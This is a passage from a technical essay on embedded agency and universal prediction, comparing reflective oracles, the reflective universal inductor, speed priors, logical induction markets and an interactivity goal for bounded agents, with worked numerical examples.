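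These results need a class of universes that satisfies the grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that reflective oracles can supply one and introduces an alternative oracle, the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any individual machine, whereas the inductor answers questions only about the predictions of a universal mixture.

The construction has four steps:

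1. Take all machines that print a sequence of bits and can consult an oracle. Before printing each bit, a machine must fix the number of questions it may ask for that bit, and it must do so without consulting the oracle.
2. Combine each machine with the oracle. The probabilities of its possible outputs then describe a universe, and blocks of bits stand for the agent's actions and percepts.
3. Form a weighted sum of all these universes, for instance with higher weights for shorter programs. This mixture is the inductor.
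4. Let the oracle answer questions of the form "After the string x, does the inductor give the bit b a probability greater than p?"

The last step is circular because the oracle's answers depend on the inductor, which depends on machines that use those answers. The paper proves that a consistent solution exists. A machine in the class can then simulate an agent that makes decisions with the inductor, so the inductor gives positive weight to universes that contain agents using it.

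The main advantage concerns machines that stop producing output. Suppose a machine prints a 1 with probability ½, prints a 0 with probability ¼, and otherwise runs forever without printing anything more. A reflective oracle may divide the missing quarter between the two bits in any way, so the probability it gives to a 1 can be anything from ½ to ¾. The inductor leaves the missing quarter out, as M does. This difference does not affect convergence in universes that never stop producing output, because predictions based on a reflective oracle converge there too.

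The inductor also has two disadvantages. All agents that use it share the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. And because a machine can make only a limited number of queries for each bit, an agent can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, while reflective AIXI plans infinitely far ahead.

### Several consistent answers

A reflective oracle's rules do not always determine its answers. Let S be a machine that asks the oracle whether S outputs a 1 with probability greater than ½, and then outputs the *same* answer. If the oracle always answers 1, S always outputs a 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, and so is answering with a fair coin flip. The probability that S outputs a 1 can therefore be 0, ½ or 1, depending on the oracle.

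Choosing a universal machine and a set of weights may still not determine a unique ρ, because ρ can also depend on the reflective oracle. In the island example, one oracle leaves the agent on the first island forever, while another lets it cross. More evidence cannot always show which oracle is better, since using either one makes its forecasts come true. Agents that must predict one another also need to share an oracle, because the proof that the mixture contains its own users applies only to users of the same oracle.

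The freedom to choose an oracle can be useful. Wyeth proposes choosing a cooperative one for games between copies of an agent, but he had not yet studied how it would behave. Orseau and Ring's designers would also have to make this choice, and their knowledge of physics does not settle it.

### What the agents can't represent

All these agents have unlimited computing power. A real agent in a computable world has no reflective oracle, and neither do the other agents it meets. In such a world, M already gives positive weight to the contents of the agent's memory. Including oracle machines adds worlds that contain *ideal* predictors. This mainly makes the theory of such predictors consistent, and doesn't make its hypotheses about real computers more accurate.

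Wyeth accepts this limitation and studies how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. He notes that every agent in a world with limited computing power is also limited, so his approach risks producing a "theory of nothing". One could consider a series of worlds with increasing computing power, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than that of its surroundings. He no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent should use limited resources, since AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad.

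In Orseau and Ring's equation, a slow program leaves a half-finished calculation in memory, and ρ includes the consequences. Self-reflective AIXI, however, always completes its calculation before it acts. It can learn that radiation changes its actions, but it cannot choose to think for less time when the computer is getting hot. This is a serious gap if one wants to use these mixtures for ρ.

The agents also keep the division into actions and percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts both into one sequence, but it fixes in advance which symbols count as the agent's actions, and the agent's memory appears only through its effects on those symbols. A fault that deletes half the agent's memory doesn't affect the sequence until the agent acts or perceives something differently. One could apply the mixture to the memory contents π_1, π_2, … instead, but as with M, the designers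 would still have to supply the map from the world's state to π_t.

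## Distributions that a finite machine can compute

No computer can run a reflective oracle, so designers who want actual values of ρ need something weaker. They can penalize each hypothesis for its running time, which limits how much the programs they haven't yet run can contribute. They can also bet on what a program will output before anyone has run it. More recently, researchers have started with an agent of limited capacity and asked what it should aim for.

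### Penalizing slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first "speed prior" in 2002. It relies on a search that proceeds in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so phase 10 gives a 3-bit program 128 steps and a 10-bit program a single step. The prior of a string x is

S_Fast(x) = the sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) · (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x in phase i)

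Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this equals the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x) up to a constant factor, where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. They propose a variant that counts the program's length only once:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. The three priors can therefore disagree about which of two programs explains the data better:

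| Prior | 10 bits, 4,096 steps | 15 bits, 32 steps | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−15) | 32 to 1 for the shorter program |
| S_Fast (up to a constant) | 2^(−32) | 2^(−35) | 8 to 1 for the shorter program |
| S_Kt | 2^(−22) | 2^(−20) | 4 to 1 for the faster program |

Soares's time-limited predictor gave zero weight to any world slower than its limit, including the one it was in. A speed prior instead gives every program some weight. Under S_Kt, a world that takes 10^30 steps to simulate starts with the same weight as a fast one whose program is 100 bits longer.

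### The cost of an estimate

Unlike M, S_Fast has a known limit on the weight that unfinished programs can still add, which is 2^(−k) after k phases. Suppose that after 20 phases the search has found a total weight of 0.00003 for x followed by a 1, and 0.00001 for x followed by a 0. Later phases can add less than 0.000001 to their sum, so the share of a 1 lies between 0.73 and 0.76. More phases narrow the range further.

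The first k phases take 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps. For S_Fast, a string of n bits needs about 2n phases in the worst case, ignoring smaller terms. That amounts to roughly 10^14 steps for 20 bits and more than 10^62 for 100 bits. S_Kt takes much longer because it penalizes very long programs less, and there are many of them. Filan and colleagues can show only that the remainder after k phases is at most 2/(k + 1). Reducing this bound to one in a million takes about two million phases, each more than twice as long as the one before. Their algorithms take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt.

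By the diagonal argument, no algorithm can approximate either prior in polynomial time on all strings, because both priors give good predictions on every sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. But if a polynomial-time program generates the data, computing S_Fast's forecasts along that sequence takes only polynomial time, because the search finds the program early.

### How well speed priors predict

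The halving argument for M also works here. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n bits of a sequence. A forecaster using S_Kt makes at most 100 + log₂(n²) errors, or about 140 in the first million bits and 160 in the first billion. With M the limit would stay at 100, so the penalty for running time raises it by only about 60 errors in a billion bits.

The results differ for random sources. Filan and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time program can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor, then S_Kt's expected loss over n steps is at most order √(n log n) more than that of a forecaster who knows the source. They could not prove this for S_Fast, and they suspect it is false. A program that prints n fair coin flips has to contain the flips, so it is about n bits long. Apart from the penalty for time, S_Kt gives the flips a probability of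 about 2^(−n), as the fair coin does. S_Fast counts the program's length twice and gives them about 2^(−2n). S_Fast is easier to compute than S_Kt, but it has no known guarantee for a world in which gliders arrive at random.

An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but its user must set advance limits on how long the calculation of the true probabilities may take and how much of a program it may read. If the true source exceeds these limits, the guarantee no longer applies. S_Kt needs no such limits, but nobody can calculate it for long strings.

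### Whether the world is likely to be fast

Speed priors also assume that the world is more likely to follow laws that take fewer steps to simulate. In the shield example, suppose laws A and B have descriptions of equal length, but simulating the gliders of law A takes four times as many steps. Under S_Kt, law A then has a weight of 1/5, so the heart alone has a value of 0.9 and the shielded heart 0.8. The designers would leave out the shield because gliders take more steps to simulate, which seems a poor reason to think that there are none.

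A speed prior supplies the same three parts of ρ as M and leaves the other two to the designers. It improves on M because a computer can calculate its conditional probabilities with a known error, at least for short strings and for longer ones that a fast program generates.

### A market in mathematical statements

Suppose the designers have a program W that simulates their world exactly, and they want to know whether the heart is intact at step one million. The answer follows from W by arithmetic. Ordinary probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the designers must immediately assign a probability of 0 or 1 to the heart being intact, even if they have no time to run W.

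*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this requirement. Its method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a "deductive process" adds proven statements to a list. Each statement's probability is its price that day, between 0 and 1, in a market where a share in the statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false.

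Each trader is a program that, on day n, can run for a time polynomial in n and then submits orders whose size can depend on the prices. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the statements published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then. From that day on, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from statements that are never individually proved. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once there is a proof that at least one of the two statements is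 true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market for any deductive process. Each day, the program adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade. Such prices exist because orders must change gradually with the prices, so if the supertrader buys at a low price and sells at a high one, it does neither at some price in between.

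### Pricing a program's output before running it

Let s_n be the statement "W prints a 1 at step n", and suppose the deductive process takes 2^n days to settle s_n. On day 50 it has settled only s_1 to s_5. The market still has to list a price for s_50, which will remain open for about 10^15 days.

Suppose W always prints a 1, and consider a trader that buys one share whenever the price of s_n on day n is below 0.9, waits until the deductive process confirms s_n, and then repeats. It never has more than 90 cents at risk and gains at least 10 cents each time. If such opportunities kept appearing, it would exploit the market, so from some day on the price of s_n on day n is at least 0.9. The same argument works for any level below 1. There need not be a proof that W *always* prints a 1, as long as each s_n is provable.

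Suppose instead that W prints a 1 in 70% of steps, with no pattern that a polynomial-time trader could use. At a price of 0.5, buying would gain 20 cents a share on average, so the price has to approach 0.7. Similarly, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given very late digit of π is a 7, if those digits are as hard to predict as they appear.

The prices also come to reflect relations between statements. If W prints exactly one of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 at each step, the sum of the prices of the three possibilities approaches 1, even while nobody can tell which is right. If W always prints a 0 when a faster helper program reports an error, the price of "W prints a 0" ends up at least as high as the price of "the helper reports an error".

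W can contain the market itself, since the market is an ordinary program and, unlike the reflective universal inductor, needs no oracle. Suppose W prints a 1 exactly when the price of s_n on day n is below 50 cents. Traders could profit by buying if the price were well below 50 cents or by selling if it were well above, so the price has to settle close to 50 cents. The forecasts then lose about one bit per step, the same as a constant forecast of ½. The traders can't do better because their orders aren't allowed to change abruptly as the price crosses 50 cents.

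A trader that could calculate the price itself would avoid this restriction. It could work out in advance what W prints and place a fixed order on the correct side. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a polynomial-time trader could exploit them, so no logical inductor runs in polynomial time, for much the same reason as with speed priors.

### Learning from observations

W is usually unknown, so ρ also has to learn from data. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b_1, b_2 and so on to the language that do not appear in the axioms. These can stand for the bits of π_1, π_2 and so on. The probability of a string such as 011 is then the price of "b_1 is 0, b_2 is 1 and b_3 is 1".

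Let P_∞(x) be the price that the market approaches for the string x as the days go on. There is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(x) > C · M(x) for every string x, so the total log loss of P_∞ never exceeds M's by more than log₂(1/C) bits. However large a constant c we choose, P_∞(x) > c · M(x) for some string x, so M does not match P_∞ in the same way. For example, P_∞ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of answering every question that the axioms of arithmetic leave open, which M cannot do. P_∞ also has no missing probability, so unlike M, it does not need to be normalized.

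P_∞ assigns a probability above zero to every statement that the axioms leave open, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market. The trader starts with $1 and buys a share in the statement for 50 cents when the price falls to ½, another for 25 cents when it falls to ¼, and so on. If the price went to zero, its number of shares would grow without limit while its total spending stayed below $1. Each share might be worth $1, because no proof ever rules the statement out.

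Conditional probabilities are ratios of prices, and early on these ratios can exceed 1. Before its prices reflect the logic of "and", the market may list "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, making the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The result extends to a list of conditions that grows by one each day, provided that a polynomial-time program can generate the list. Such a program may not be able to generate a record of observations from a world that is random or slow to compute.

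The comparison with M applies only to the limit, P_∞, which is limit-computable, as M's conditional probabilities are. A computer can calculate the price on a given day exactly.

### No guarantee for any particular day

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone sets every price on day 23 to zero, or makes the prices wrong for the first billion days. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day, which is a serious problem for designers who have to install a program on a particular day. The learning theorems guarantee that prices eventually come within any chosen distance of the right value, but they don't limit how long this takes.

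Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and say that it uses its resources inefficiently. Wyeth says that the best current proposals for putting probabilities on the results of computations are claimed to beat all polynomial-time heuristics but take exponential time themselves. He finds the infra-Bayesian approach, which doesn't use such probabilities, more promising. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in quadratic time, reduces the computation the market needs, but the market then learns fewer patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

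Logical inductors also never become certain of some general truths. Suppose W keeps the heart intact forever, and the deductive process proves this for each step in turn, but the general claim has no proof. The price of "the heart is intact at every step" then stays below 1, even in the limit. Any computable method whose beliefs are logically consistent in the limit will also fail to become certain of some general claims whose instances all hold.

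### Using a logical inductor to make decisions

A logical inductor doesn't control which questions it processes or when it stops, so it can't solve the Heating Up game by itself. Garrabrant later described two further obstacles to basing decisions on it.

One problem is that nobody observes the results of actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and chooses the action with the higher expected gain conditional on taking it. If the market prices imply that taking the $10 note would gain nothing, the agent takes the $5 note. A trader might try to correct the prices by buying shares in "the agent takes the $10 note and gains $10". But the agent takes the $5 note, so the statement is false and the shares are worthless. The mistake can therefore last forever without anyone exploiting the market.

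Orseau and Ring's designers can avoid this if W takes π_1 as an input. "W keeps the heart intact when π_1 has a shield" is then a claim about a calculation, so the deductive process will settle it whichever program the designers install, and traders can profit from correcting its price. If W also simulates the designers, it contains only the program they actually install, and the same obstacle applies.

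The other obstacle concerns facts that an agent learns by calculating. Suppose a reliable predictor offers to pay $10,000 if a certain digit of π is even, but only to agents that would pay $100 if it were odd. Before anyone calculates the digit, agreeing has an expected value of ½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = $4,950. Once the agent knows that the digit is odd, paying just loses $100. An agent with an ordinary prior can evaluate the whole policy using the beliefs it had before learning the fact. A logical inductor's earlier prices don't reflect the digit, but they also don't reflect anything else it has worked out since, which it may need to evaluate the policy. No known method removes one calculated fact from the later prices and keeps the rest.

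Logical induction helps most with one of the five things missing from ρ, the procedure for the conditional probabilities, because it assigns probabilities to consequences that nobody has had time to calculate. It also provides a very broad class of possible worlds, whose weights emerge from the trading instead of an explicit rule. The designers have to include the map to π_t in the statements they write. They also use these statements to decide whether π_1 is evidence, by either making it an input to W or conditioning on its installation.

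### An agent with limited capacity

The third approach treats limited capacity as part of the problem from the start. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* is named after the idea that the world is always too big for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting rather than settle on a fixed solution.

The paper's world is a grid or a similar arrangement of cells that can simulate any program. Every cell follows the same local rule, as in the Game of Life, so predicting a region further ahead requires knowing a wider border around it. In the Game of Life, the state of a 10 by 10 square after ten steps depends on the current state of the surrounding 30 by 30 square, which includes 800 cells outside the original one.

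This locality would help designers find ρ in such a world. To predict the square for ten steps, designers who know the rule need only a distribution over the 800 surrounding cells, however large the grid is. The paper doesn't provide that distribution, and those cells have 2^800 possible arrangements.

The agent occupies a fixed set of cells and is an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. At each step it reads an input, writes an output and updates its state. It cannot produce every behaviour, because with finitely many states and no new input it must eventually repeat itself. Simulating one step of the automaton may take several steps of the world, in which case the agent is slower than its surroundings.

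### Complex but predictable behaviour

The paper proposes a goal for such an agent, which it calls interactivity. Let K(y) be the length of the shortest program that prints y, and K(y | x) the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x as input. If the past is the agent's record of inputs and outputs so far, and the future is its record over the next T steps, then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

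An agent that always outputs 0 in an unchanging world scores about zero on interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 fresh coin flips also scores about zero, since the past doesn't help to predict them. An agent that repeats its previous 1,000 coin flips scores about 1,000, because the future is complex by itself but easy to describe given the past. The paper proposes that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, but describes this thesis as speculative. The last example is a reason to doubt it, since repeating earlier flips involves very little adaptation.

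The main theorem relates the highest possible interactivity to the agent's capacity C, which is roughly how much its internal state can hold:

α · C − constant < highest interactivity ≤ C + constant

where α is a fraction below 1. The upper bound holds because a description of the automaton is also a description of the behaviour it generates. For the lower bound, the agent uses part of its capacity to store its past and the rest to search through possible futures for one that scores well.

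The proof assumes that the automaton alone generates the behaviour, although the record also includes the automaton's inputs. If the surroundings keep repeating the same patternless string of 1,000 bits, even an automaton with a single internal state has an interactivity of about 1,000. The upper bound can then hold only if the constant also covers the complexity of the surroundings, so the bound may be of little use for a small agent in a complicated world.

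### Experiments with agents that predict themselves

Since K is uncomputable, the experiments replace it with prediction errors. The agent has no environment and observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chooses the agent's actions, and a linear predictor estimates its future actions.

At each step, the network plans ten actions ahead. One copy of the predictor stays frozen during these ten steps, while another keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps were 5, 6 and 7 and the learning copy's were 5, 3 and 1, the score would be 18 − 9 = 9. The network then changes slightly to raise this score, the agent takes one action, and the predictor learns from it.

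Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear function, failed to sustain their scores, and their actions had no predictable structure. Purely linear networks sustained their scores, and their actions formed slowly changing waves. A fixed linear predictor can follow these waves for a short time, but only a predictor that keeps learning can follow them for long. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and making them deeper raised it a lot.

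The networks had at most four layers, but the training method calculates through all ten planned steps, so a four-layer network behaves as though it had 40 layers. This can make learning unstable, and the paper suggests that it may explain part of the nonlinear networks' failure. The experiment therefore tests how well certain networks keep learning under one training method, and has no bearing on how well an agent can predict a world outside itself.

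### A different question from ρ

This work mostly replaces the question of how to find ρ. Interactivity applies to one sequence and involves no probability distribution. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* states that the goal is not to learn an accurate model of the world. Designers who want to protect a heart could not use interactivity to decide whether to add a shield. If they chose interactivity as their utility function u, they would still need ρ to predict how interactive each initial program would be.

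It also gives a different reason for an agent to learn. If the predictor in the experiments stops learning, the two copies make identical errors and the score is zero by definition. The choice of goal therefore makes learning necessary, whereas in Orseau and Ring's framework, whether the best program learns depends on the world.

The paper restricts the possible worlds to those with a uniform local rule. This excludes no computation, since such worlds can simulate any program. The paper also uses a simple map from the world to the agent, in which the agent is whatever occupies a fixed set of cells. This works for a computer that stays in place on the grid, but a moving pattern such as a glider soon leaves those cells. The paper does not address the weights of the possible worlds, the conditional probabilities or the status of π_1 as evidence, because an agent that seeks interactivity never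 has to compare possible worlds.
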